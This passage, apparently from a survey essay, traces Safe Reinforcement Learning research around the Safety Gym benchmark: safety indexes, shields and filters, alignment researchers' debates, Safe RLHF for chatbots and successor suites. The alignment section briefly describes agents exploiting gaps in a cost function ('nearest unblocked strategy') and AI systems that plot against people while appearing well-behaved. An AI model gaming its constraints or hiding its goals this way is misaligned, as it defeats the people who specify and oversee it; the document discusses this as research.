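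Researchers can set the limit to zero instead. Since costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost, so in theory this restores the hard constraint. But it causes problems for a Lagrangian method. The measured cost can never fall below the limit, so the ordinary multiplier can rise but never fall. The agent also learns what is dangerous only by violating the constraint. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Haitong Ma and colleagues at Tsinghua University, argues that an agent penalized only after a violation can't settle on a policy with no violations, because without violations it would stop receiving the penalty that taught it to avoid them.

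The other obstacle was the lack of an analytical model. Safety Gym gives an agent sensor readings and leaves the physics to MuJoCo, so researchers have no explicit f and g to put into the barrier condition. Schoellig's Dynamic Systems Lab cites the lack of analytical models and constraint specifications as reasons why OpenAI's general Gym interface, on which Safety Gym is built, has limited appeal to control researchers. Safety Gym partly addressed the lack of constraint specifications by reporting costs, but it did not provide models. Ma and colleagues left some safe controllers out of their Safety Gym experiments because those methods needed a dynamics model.

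### Asking the simulator instead of the equations

In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021, Zhao, He and Liu adapted the safe set algorithm to work without equations for the robot's dynamics. Changliu Liu, the last author, runs a control laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and had published the original algorithm with Masayoshi Tomizuka in 2014. It keeps a robot safe by keeping an energy-like function, called a safety index, low. Instead of equations, the new version needs only a simulator that can compute what would happen if the robot took a given action.

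For a robot near an obstacle at distance d, the index is:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k ḋ

Here d_min is the smallest permitted distance, ḋ is the distance's rate of change, and σ, n and k are constants the designer chooses. The index is high when the robot is close or approaching fast. An action is safe if it lowers a positive index or keeps a negative one from rising above zero.

The constants must be chosen so that a safe action always exists. With n set to 1, the rule that Zhao and colleagues derive reduces to k ≥ v_max/|a_min|, the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. If the top speed is 2 m/s and the robot can brake at 2 m/s², the smallest allowed k is 1 second. With that k, and ignoring the small margin σ, the robot must keep a clearance of 2 metres when it approaches at 2 m/s, although it could stop within 1 metre. At 1 m/s it must keep 1 metre, although it could stop within 25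 centimetres. An exact reachability calculation would allow the shorter distances. The index restricts movement more, but its formula is easy to evaluate.

While the robot drives, the algorithm checks the action that an ordinary PPO agent proposes. If the action is unsafe, the search works as follows:

1. Pick several directions in the space of actions, starting from the proposed one.
2. Move outwards along each direction in growing steps until an action passes the safety test.
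3. Halve the interval repeatedly to find the boundary between unsafe and safe actions.
4. Choose the boundary action closest to the original proposal.

If no direction leads to a safe action, the algorithm samples the whole action space and searches again. To test each action, it runs MuJoCo one step forward and then restores the earlier state. The method is "model-free" only in the sense that nobody has to write down the equations for the dynamics. On a real robot, it would need an accurate simulator or learned model to test actions before each move.

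Zhao and colleagues built eight environments from Safety Gym's parts, using the Point and Doggo robots, the Goal and Push tasks, and hazards or pillars. They set the cost limit to zero for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but both exceeded it. The filtered agent had no violations in any environment, even during training, and earned 95% (±9 points) of the reward of existing safe methods. The guarantee assumes that no more than one obstacle is ever close enough to matter, which is hard to reconcile with the clutter in Safety Gym's standard level 2 environments.

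It also assumes continuous time, whereas a simulator moves in finite steps. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with steps of 0.01 seconds, and control computed for continuous time let the safety index jump to a large positive value partway through the run. Their revised version adds a margin larger than the distance the robot can close in one step, which is about 2 centimetres at 2 m/s. They also had to stop the robot from circling an obstacle at a constant distance, because it could then stay in an unsafe state indefinitely without getting any worse. The revised version still assumes one critical obstacle at a time.

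Weiye Zhao, the first author, is a switcher by the definition used here. He had a paper at a 2019 workshop on reinforcement learning in games, according to the publications listed in *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark from the same laboratory. But Safety Gym probably didn't lead him to safety research. He and Liu published a paper on safe collaboration between people and robots at the 2020 American Control Conference, which normally closes submissions the previous September, two months before OpenAI released the benchmark. He continued to work on safety afterward. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) replaces the simulator with a model learned from data, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

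### Learning a guarantee at Tsinghua

The Tsinghua group worked mainly on self-driving cars, and Shengbo Eben Li, one of its senior members, had published on vehicle control for years. In the 2021 paper on zero violations, Ma and colleagues kept the Lagrangian approach but changed what the constraint measures. The agent has to choose actions that lower the safety index whenever it is too high, rather than keep its total cost down, and it learns from experience which actions will do this. The index rises before a collision, which gives the agent a warning. The trained policies had no violations on Safety Gym, but the agent could still make mistakes during training. This result is weaker than Carnegie Mellon's, but the method doesn't need a simulator that can be rewound.

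*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021), again with Ma as first author, presents an algorithm that adjusts σ, n and k while training the policy, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. The goal is an index that leaves a safe action available in every state the agent encounters. Ma and colleagues calculated d and ḋ from Safety Gym's lidar and motion sensors, set the cost threshold to zero, and compared the result with a fixed, hand-designed index and with plain distance. Their baselines used feasible actor-critic, an earlier method from the same group that replaces the single multiplier λ with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. If no policy can make a state safe, its multiplier keeps growing, which helps identify the boundary of the feasible region.

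The group then built reachability into the constraint. In a 2022 ICML paper, Dongjie Yu, Ma, Li and Jianyu Chen replaced the expected sum of costs with the worst constraint value on the agent's future path. The corner-cutting policy in the earlier example violates this constraint even if it spends only one step in the hazard. They tested the method on Safety Gym and on safe-control-gym, the Toronto benchmark.

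These papers are less independent of the work at Carnegie Mellon than the separate affiliations suggest. Liu, one of the inventors of the safety index, co-wrote both of the 2021 papers led by Ma. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, also treats the two groups' work on safety indexes together. A count by institution would show two control groups discovering Safety Gym separately, even though one was working with Liu and using the safety index developed by the other.

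### Robots with wheels and logic with probabilities

Dohyeong Kim and Songhwai Oh, roboticists at Seoul National University, stayed closer to the benchmark's definition of safety. Their 2022 method in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* combines WCSAC's limit on the worst episodes with updates like CPO's. They trained simulated robots to navigate and then tried the method on a real four-wheeled Jackal robot. Few of the machine learning groups tested their methods on real robots.

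Verification researchers try to prove that a system meets a logical specification. To reinforcement learning they contributed the shield, a component that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of the specification. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields from the filters used in control because shields are computed on a simplified model with finitely many states. A Safety Gym robot has continuous positions and speeds, so the usual proof doesn't apply to it.

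Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London dealt with this in 2024 by replacing exact proof with sampling. Their agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to imagine many short futures before it acts. If too many of them end in a violation, a cautious backup policy takes over. A standard result in statistics gives the number m of imagined futures needed to estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong:

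m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The shield must sample 265 futures for its estimate to be within 10 percentage points with 99% confidence. The calculation covers only sampling error, so more samples won't help if the learned model is wrong about where the robot will slide. Goodall and Belardinelli chose Safety Gym to compare their shield more directly with popular constrained learning algorithms. Belardinelli was not a safe control researcher, but he had worked on guarantees for years, checking logical properties of systems with several agents.

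### A theorem from Princeton, tested on the successor

By 2025 control researchers were using the benchmark to answer an objection from machine learning, that a filter which overrides an agent's actions also stops it from learning the best behaviour. One example is the paper by Donggeon David Oh, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac, who work in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton, and Haimin Hu, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins. Fisac had combined reachability with reinforcement learning before Safety Gym appeared. Oh's earlier work includes a 2023 paper on barrier functions for fixed-wing drones, so he came from control research.

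Their starting point is the largest safe set, written Ω*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. A perfect filter replaces any action that could take the agent out of Ω* and leaves every other action alone. The theorem has three parts:

- An agent trained behind such a filter never leaves Ω*, whatever algorithm trains it.
- An algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter.
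- If the agent learns a policy within ε of the best possible behind the filter, that policy and the filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and lets every safe action through. The agent behind the filter therefore chooses from the same set of actions as an agent given the rules in advance, so the best long-run reward must be the same for both.

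Suppose that in some state turning left would earn 5 points but cause a crash, going straight earns 3 and turning right earns 1. If the filter replaces left with right, choosing left earns 1, so the agent learns to go straight. It finds the best safe action without any information about the filter. The theorem doesn't apply to an overcautious filter that also blocks going straight, which would leave the agent with 1 point.

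Oh and colleagues assume that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, rewards are bounded, training always starts inside Ω*, Ω* is not empty, and a perfect filter exists. They also require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. If gusts of wind have no maximum size, every action near a wall has some chance of causing a crash, however small, and Ω* may be empty. Engineers usually avoid this by assuming a maximum gust. The convergence result also covers only algorithms with a proof of convergence, which those using deep neural networks generally lack.

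They ran the experiments in *Safety Gymnasium* with the Car robot on two tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a fixed target among four pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it drives fast around a circle without crossing the wall. The obstacles stay in the same places, unlike those in the original Safety Gym, and a violation ends the episode, so these results can't be compared directly with the scores from Ray and colleagues.

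A perfect filter was out of reach. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit for exact reachability at six dimensions, while the robot's sensors return 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other. They instead learned an approximate value V and a fallback policy with the approach from Fisac's 2019 work. It replaces the usual sum of rewards with the lowest safety margin on the path:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

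Here x′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. One version of the filter intervenes when this learned value drops too low. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the robot comes safely to a stop.

The simulating filter had no violations in either task over five runs. The filter that relied on the learned value had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary SAC agent whose episodes ended at a violation. Both filtered agents matched or beat the final reward of the other two. On Circle, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because the filter kept it away from the wall and more of its experience was useful. On Goal, the robot could often drive straight to the target, so the filter affected learning speed less.

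The results fit the theorem, but the comparison favours the filters. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They omit the fallback policy's earlier 2 million training steps, when an agent still learning what is dangerous would normally commit some violations. Oh and colleagues state that all methods had networks of equal capacity, but their appendix lists layers of 64 units for CPO and 256 for the others. CPO was also the only constrained learning baseline, and it was the one that exceeded the limit in the original Safety Gym tests. The simulating filter's guarantee depends on a stationary car being safe among stationary pillars, so it would not hold for an aeroplane or among Safety Gym's moving gremlins.

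Oh and colleagues say they chose *Safety Gymnasium* because they wanted a standard, widely used test for constrained reinforcement learning that would check their theorem directly and give consistent results across tasks. They say it keeps Safety Gym's original aim of testing whether an agent can learn the best policy without giving up safety during training, and they hope others will use their method as a baseline. The group already had its own tools and problems, including filters for car racing and walking robots, and used the benchmark to show machine learning researchers what those tools could do.

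### Groups that tested elsewhere

Other groups with the same interests never used Safety Gym for their main tests, so a count of its users would miss them. Hanna Krasowski, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a survey of provably safe reinforcement learning in 2023. They compared methods that replace unsafe actions, project them onto safe ones or remove them from the agent's choices. They tested these methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Both have equations short enough to write down, and the group needs such equations for its reachability calculations, which enclose every state the system might enter.

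Difficulty was another reason to stay with small systems. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) trained agents on problems with only two to four state dimensions and found that avoiding every violation was already hard, especially when the highest rewards lay close to the edge of the safe region. Earlier methods needed hundreds of violations to earn a decent reward, while theirs had none. Luo and Ma are machine learning researchers, not control engineers, so using a method from control could lead even researchers in the field Safety Gym was built for away from it.

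The Toronto group wrote safe-control-gym because Safety Gym had no interface that suited both controllers and learning agents. In examples Brunke and colleagues ran on it, a predictive controller with a rough model of a quadrotor needed 80 seconds of flight data to correct the model and respect its limits. The reinforcement learning agents had a different task, balancing a pole on a cart, and each used more than nine hours of simulated experience.

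## Alignment-motivated researchers and Safety Gym

Control engineers thought a limit on average cost was too weak. Researchers worried about advanced AI objected instead that someone still has to write the cost function. Safe exploration had been on their agenda since 2016, when Amodei and others included it among the five practical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They classed it as a problem of bad behaviour during learning, separate from the problems caused by a wrong objective, which are the main focus of alignment research.

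### The objection and the reply

Ray and colleagues set out the objection themselves when they released Safety Gym. It has four steps:

1. An advanced agent is safe only if it behaves as its user intends.
2. A designer can write a reward function that looks correct but leads to harmful behaviour.
3. Constrained reinforcement learning needs cost functions as well as a reward, and usually a designer has to write those too.
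4. The designer can get a cost function wrong in the same ways, for example by leaving out a kind of harm.

On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem from specifying the reward function to specifying the cost function. Suppose a household robot incurs a cost when it touches a vase, but the designer forgot about the table under the vase. The robot can then break the vase by bumping into the table and still incur no cost.

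Many alignment researchers were trying to avoid handwritten specifications altogether. Some trained reward functions on people's judgments of which behaviour was better, a method Amodei helped develop in 2017. Others penalised agents for changing their surroundings more than the task required.

Ray and colleagues reply that any technique for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do narrows the search, so people can teach the safety rules with fewer examples and the agent will follow them more reliably. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer better between tasks than rewards do. A cost for hitting a person matters whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets is little help in learning to assemble anything else. Their experiments tested neither conjecture, because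 Safety Gym calculates its costs automatically.

The reply shows that constraints are compatible with learning from people. A learned cost can be wrong, but a learned reward can be too, so the objection gives no special reason to avoid constraints. The conjecture about transfer is plausible for robots that do similar work. It is weaker for surgical robots, one of the applications Ray and colleagues mention, because a surgical robot has to cut people and would need a more precise rule than an assembly robot.

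### Reception on the alignment forums

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a weekly digest of alignment research, highlighted Safety Gym in issue 76, about two weeks after the release. Flo Dorner, the contributor who wrote the summary, was enthusiastic and expected the clear formal problem, the ready-made environments and OpenAI's prestige to bring more of the machine learning community into this branch of safe exploration.

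Dorner accepted that constraints might only shift the burden of specification, but suspected that people often think in terms of limits rather than exact trade-offs. Dorner also hoped that constrained agents would produce more examples of the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an agent forbidden from one harmful action takes the most similar action still allowed, as with the robot that bumps the table.

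Shah was less enthusiastic. He wrote that an untrained policy has no information about the constraints, so it has to violate them to learn what they are. Training without any violations would need another source of information, such as an overseer. In Safety Gym, a Point robot that trains for 10 million steps and is unsafe in 2.5% of them, the rate that corresponds to the standard limit, takes 250,000 unsafe steps. Later users of the benchmark who reported no violations during training supplied extra information. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used a simulator they could rewind.

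Shah also doubted that the problem mattered much for long-term safety. He worried mainly about an AI system that plots against people because it has different goals, and less about one that doesn't yet know what people want it to avoid. Earlier in 2019, in issue 57, *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, he had made the related point that engineers can probably formally specify the safety rules for traffic lights, but nobody can do that for what people want from advanced AI.

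His survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, links to more than 300 articles. Its summary covers safe reinforcement learning in two sentences, which say that avoiding mistakes during training requires either a formal definition of a mistake or an overseer who steps in before one happens. The summary then suggests that never making a mistake is too much to ask of an agent, since people make them too, and that the more important goal is an agent that always tries to do what people want.

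Over the next few weeks, Shah and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger debated on the Alignment Forum what safe exploration means. Shah distinguished exploration across episodes, where the training algorithm makes the agent try different actions to find rewards, from exploration within an episode, where the trained policy gathers information about its situation. Safety Gym counts violations throughout training, so it mainly tests the first kind.

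Hubinger agreed that this work was useful but wanted to know what the agent learns from exploring. He imagined an agent trained to reach the end of a maze, where there happens to be a green arrow. The agent may learn to look for green arrows instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploration makes the agent better at finding arrows but gives it no reason to try going to the end and find out which goal people meant. Safety Gym can't reveal this kind of failure because it scores the agent on rewards and costs that the designer has fixed in advance.

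Ray joined the discussion and said he had worked on Safety Gym. He repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. He expected that, for now, methods that learn from less experience would also be safer. He also doubted that accidents form a clear category, because engineers want a robot arm to avoid both collisions and motions that wear it out. His examples came from robotics, while Hubinger and Shah repeatedly discussed agents with goals of their own.

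*Shaping the exploration of the motivation space*, a later post, makes a distinction close to Hubinger's, between what a model tries during training and why it does so. It argues that safety researchers should work on both, especially the second, and says that shaping exploration is relatively absent from safety discussions.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Some alignment researchers had already noticed that a paper with "safe" in its title might have little to do with their concerns. A writer on the Alignment Forum complained that "Safe Policy Learning from Observations", a paper featured in the newsletter, used "safe" or "safety" 34 times without making clear what it meant. The writer traced the usage to García and Fernández's 2015 survey and concluded that it meant the ordinary safety of factories, streets and aircraft. The writer believed that many more people worked on this kind of safety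 than on existential risk, and that their work might make AI safety more respectable but might also make the number of people working on existential risk seem larger than it was.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the mathematician Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help with existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He distinguished this from AI safety in general, which includes preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Neither safe exploration nor constrained reinforcement learning is among the ten areas.

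Two of the areas are close to it. Critch gave 4 out of 10 to minimising side effects, because it could help prevent accidents and harm to third parties. He gave 1 out of 10 to robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under conditions that differ from training. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their products reliable, so progress on robustness mostly lets them release the products sooner.

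Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, disagreed in the comments. Critch had assumed that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano thought a company was more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a system when its reliability and speed scores add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 5 to 7, the company can let speed fall from 5 to 3, and the public gets a more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability dominates such decisions so much that it makes sense to treat it as the only factor.

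The same disagreement applies to safe exploration, though neither of them mentioned it. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world. A method that prevents accidents there could make that training safer, or it could persuade a company to start it earlier. A researcher who shared Critch's view would have little reason to spend a year on Safety Gym.

### Few alignment papers on the benchmark

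A search of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong, the newsletter's index and work on learning constraints from human feedback found no clear case of an alignment-motivated paper from outside OpenAI that ran experiments on Safety Gym. Newsletter titles began to describe the contents with issue 54. Of the 120 issues from that one onwards, only issues 76 and 124 mention safe exploration in the title, and issue 124 is about shields. Titles name only the main item, and the search could have missed papers that nobody discussed on a forum, so a few users probably exist, though a large group would have been easier to find.

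Ray and colleagues had suggested to alignment critics that agents could learn costs from people. Shashank Reddy Chirra and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by training agents on Safety Gymnasium with a cost function learned from an evaluator's feedback. They said they did this because designing a cost function, or evaluating it at every step, can take a lot of resources. They did not cite advanced AI as a reason, so their paper is not alignment-motivated under the definition used here.

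Ami Beuret describes two ways of learning constraints from data. One uses trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, and the other uses pairwise comparisons, which require no unsafe examples. In both cases the learned constraint is deliberately cautious. The agent then trains in a learned model of its environment, as a LAMBDA agent does.

### The environments alignment groups used

Alignment researchers had their own test environments before Safety Gym. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person and take over the blocking. The classifier prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were simple, but did less well when they were complicated.

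The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes similar work on agents that meet new environments. Blocking dangerous actions with a classifier and combining several models both led to fewer catastrophes, but they reduced performance by different amounts. About 100 people attended the workshop six months before OpenAI released Safety Gym, so alignment organisations and machine learning researchers were already meeting to discuss these problems.

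DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and colleagues released in 2017, has eight small grid worlds, only one of which is for safe exploration. In that one, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island without stepping into the water. Four others test whether an agent does what its designer meant, by giving it a visible reward but scoring it with a hidden performance function that also reflects the designer's unstated wishes. In one of these, an agent can earn its full reward by pushing a box into a corner where nobody can get it out, but this lowers its hidden score.

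The hidden score largely explains why Safety Gym did not suit alignment researchers. Safety Gym gives the agent a cost signal for every unsafe step, so it tests whether the agent can follow a rule it is given. To test whether an agent behaves well when the designer has left a rule out, a researcher would have to withhold that signal.

In *Introducing SafeLife*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) presented another alignment-motivated environment on 4 December 2019, less than two weeks after Safety Gym came out. They worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. SafeLife tests whether an agent can do its task without otherwise changing its surroundings. Its rules are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die, so a small disturbance can spread widely. Given the dates, its developers must have started long before Safety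 Gym was available.

Alexander Turner and colleagues, who worked on side effects because they were concerned about advanced AI, chose SafeLife for a 2020 paper. Their method penalises an agent when an action changes its ability to achieve another, randomly generated goal. An agent that destroys many patterns of cells usually changes what else it could do, so it is penalised even though nobody has listed those patterns as valuable. Safety Gym already has such a list, since it assigns costs to vases and hazards.

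DeepMind's researchers also went on to develop a method called ReQueST, which provides the extra information that Shah said was necessary. It works in four stages:

1. People move around the environment safely, and a neural network learns to simulate it from their recordings.
2. The method generates imagined behaviour in the simulator, including dangerous behaviour.
3. People watch the imagined behaviour and rate it, and a reward model learns from their ratings.
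4. The agent uses the simulator and the reward model to choose its actions in the real environment.

In 2022 Matthew Rahtz and colleagues tested a method for teaching an agent what is dangerous without anyone having to do anything dangerous. The agent collected objects in a 3D world, which it saw through a first-person camera, and paid contractors provided all the human data. It behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning. Rahtz and colleagues explained that most safe learning methods require a simulator and a programmed definition of unsafe behaviour. For many real tasks, such a definition may be impossible to write. Safety Gym supplies both, so using it would have removed the difficulty they wanted to study.

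### Safe RLHF and the language model as agent

Alignment researchers eventually used constrained reinforcement learning, but on language models instead of robots. The two communities were also moving closer at conferences. In 2023 the safe reinforcement learning workshop at IJCAI merged with that conference's older AI safety workshop, according to *2nd Safe Reinforcement Learning Workshop @ IJCAI 2023* (2023).

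The central paper is *Safe RLHF*, which Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University released in October 2023. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. One score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may be the most harmful.

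Dai and colleagues asked people to compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. People also marked each answer as harmful or harmless with the help of a list of 14 categories of harm. The team used the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model R, and the harm comparisons and labels to train a cost model C. For two answers to the same question, the cost model minimises:

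−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to rank the answers. In the other two, s is +1 for an answer that people marked as harmful and −1 for a harmless one, which pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless ones below it. If a harmful answer has a cost of 2, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.88. If its cost is −2, the probability is 0.12 and the model receives a large correction. Zero is therefore a natural limit, whereas Safety Gym's users had to choose a number such as 25.

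The chatbot then has to maximise its average reward J_R while it keeps its average cost at or below a limit close to zero. Let J_C be the average cost minus that limit. Each round of training updates the chatbot's weights θ and then the multiplier λ:

θ ← θ + (η / (1 + λ)) · gradient of (J_R − λJ_C)

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

The constants η and α set the step sizes. The first line has the same form as the update that Stooke and colleagues used on Safety Gym, including the division by 1 + λ. The second line updates the logarithm of λ, so λ cannot become negative. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J_C is 2, λ rises to 1.22. If J_C then falls to −1, λ drops to 1.08.

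Dai and colleagues used this method to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, collecting new data between rounds. On their evaluation questions, human judges found 53% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as more helpful. Three rounds of extra data would probably have improved the model under many training methods, so these figures do not show how much the multiplier contributed. A separate comparison with fixed penalties is better evidence. Models trained with very small or very large penalties did poorly on either helpfulness or harmlessness, while the adaptive multiplier balanced the two better than any fixed penalty the team tried.

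The project also provides some evidence, at least for chatbot answers, for Ray and colleagues' conjecture that separate rules are easier for people to teach. People agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). But the objection about specification still applies in part, because the team had to write the list of 14 harms. The cost model also scores only the text of an answer, so it can't detect the system Shah worried about, which behaves well for reasons of its own.

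Several members of the team worked on constrained reinforcement learning before they turned to alignment, so they were not alignment researchers who discovered constraints through Safety Gym. Dai, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang published a constrained learning method in 2022 with co-authors including Linrui Zhang, and the same group later built Safety Gymnasium.

### Successors to Safe RLHF in 2025

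Averages cause a new problem when costs can be negative. Suppose nine of a chatbot's answers each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. In Safety Gym, a safe step has a cost of zero, so it can't cancel out the cost of an unsafe one.

Xiyue Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (NeurIPS 2025), counts every cost below zero as zero. This raises the average in the example to 0.8, and the chatbot can meet the limit only if almost none of its answers are harmful. Sootla and colleagues had already changed the constraint on Safety Gym so that a good episode could not make up for a bad one.

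Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues (2025) deal with uncertainty in the measured cost. They train a language model against a pessimistic version of the limit, then test it on separate data. The model passes only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. This gives a guarantee with a chosen level of confidence, but only for the cost model's scores and for questions like those in the test. Philip Thomas, a co-author, had worked on reinforcement learning with such guarantees for years before Safety Gym.

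The Peking University group extended its approach to models that take images as well as text, and then to robots. SafeVLA (2025) trains a model to control a simulated household robot from camera images and written instructions. The robot receives penalties for events such as hitting fragile objects, and a Lagrangian multiplier keeps the total down. The group reports that the method cut total penalties by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, and that the robot completed slightly more of its tasks.

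None of these projects used Safety Gym for its experiments. The language model papers needed questions and answers, and SafeVLA needed realistic rooms and spoken-style instructions, so its developers built their own tasks. Like Safety Gym, the projects separate reward from cost, an idea whose mathematics Altman had set out in 1999.

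## Who built the successors to Safety Gym

Someone who builds a new suite has usually committed to the subject for longer than someone who uses one, because building it takes months of programming and its users then expect bug fixes. A researcher can run Safety Gym for one paper and then return to another topic. Whether a team copies the tasks onto newer software or changes the problem probably depends on whether it found OpenAI's version suitable. Between 2021 and 2024, five teams released six projects: four benchmark suites, a library of algorithms and a collection of recorded data.

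### A free simulator in Munich

Safety Gym was free, but MuJoCo, the physics simulator it runs on, was proprietary in 2019. Sven Gronauer, who worked in electrical and computer engineering at the Technical University of Munich, gives this in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) as his original reason for building a similar suite on PyBullet, a free simulator. By the time his report came out in January 2022, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code that year, so this reason mostly no longer applied. He also complained that many researchers tested only on environments of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare across papers.

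He combined four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) with four tasks to make 16 environments. He based the Reach task on Safety Gym's Goal task and took the other three from earlier papers on constrained learning. His main change was to judge safety only at the end of training, because he had in mind a robot that learns in a simulator before it starts real work. This left out safe exploration, which OpenAI had built Safety Gym to measure.

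Gronauer tried nine settings for each constrained algorithm in each environment and kept the best. TRPO-Lagrangian came first in 10 of the 16 environments, including two ties. CPO, which had far exceeded the cost limit in OpenAI's tests, ended within it in 13 environments, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian. He attributes this to reducing the random noise in the agent's actions as training went on. His result suggests that CPO did poorly in 2019 partly because of how OpenAI had set it up. It doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, because the tasks also differed and choosing the best of nine settings helps every algorithm.

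Gronauer's earlier publications include two 2021 papers that were not about safety: a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning, written with Klaus Diepold, and a study of policy gradient algorithms. If he published nothing before November 2019, he was a new entrant.

### Equations for the controller in Toronto

Angela Schoellig's laboratory at the University of Toronto came to safe robot learning from the field of control. Its *safe robot learning* web page lists her as a co-organiser of sessions on learning-based control at the Conference on Decision and Control. In their review of the field, Brunke and colleagues at the laboratory called for environments simple enough to adopt, realistic enough to represent useful robots, and easy to use for work in either control or reinforcement learning.

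Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built the *safe-control-gym* suite to meet those requirements. Its three systems are a pole balanced on a cart, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller has to hold a system steady or make it follow a path. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2022) published the final paper in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*.

The main addition is a set of equations that a controller can read. For the simplest drone, the equation is

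z̈ = T/m − g

where z̈ is the upward acceleration, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². A controller that has this equation and knows that the drone weighs 1 kg can calculate at once that it needs 9.8 newtons of thrust to hover. An agent in Safety Gym would have to find this out by trial and error.

An engineer's model of a robot is usually somewhat wrong. If the model lists a 1 kg drone as 1.5 kg, the controller applies 14.7 newtons to make it hover, and the drone instead accelerates upwards at 4.9 m/s². A learning-based controller uses the gap between the predicted and real acceleration to correct its predictions. Researchers can create such errors in the suite by varying masses and lengths, and they can also add noise to the sensors or push the robot with simulated wind.

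safe-control-gym also expresses constraints as formulas. A rule such as "stay below 2 metres" becomes z − 2 ≤ 0 at every step, and the controller can check a planned path against it before moving. In Safety Gym, the agent receives a cost of 1 after it does something unsafe. safe-control-gym's rules can also limit the control input, such as the thrust of a motor, which Safety Gym's constraints do not cover.

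Yuan and colleagues also needed a common score to compare methods fairly. Control engineers usually minimise a quadratic cost, which adds up the squared distance from the target and the squared control effort. The suite gives learning agents the negative of this cost as their reward, so both kinds of method optimise the same objective.

On these tasks, a learning-based predictive controller reached its best performance with at most about a tenth of the data that PPO and SAC needed. PPO and SAC took around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the controller's performance before any learning. Yuan and colleagues attributed most of this advantage to the approximate model the controller started with. When the planar drone had to follow a path that ran outside the permitted area, the predictive controller found a compromise that stayed within the limits, while PPO with a safety layer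 struggled. On the cart and pole, however, the two methods satisfied the constraints about equally well after training.

The suite's three systems are much simpler than a robot navigating clutter with lidar. Comparisons on them favour controllers because short, accurate equations describe how these systems move. Few people could write equally useful equations for Doggo pushing a box among pillars.

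Yuan and colleagues hoped the software would bring control and reinforcement learning researchers closer together. Schoellig presented it at a 2022 robotics conference tutorial on tools for reinforcement learning. A Toronto thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, then used it to test how well model-free learning agents respect constraints, cope with disturbances and transfer to changed conditions. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from the learning side, says it may suit research on moving policies from simulators to real robots better than Safety Gym does.

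### The same problem on newer software in Beijing

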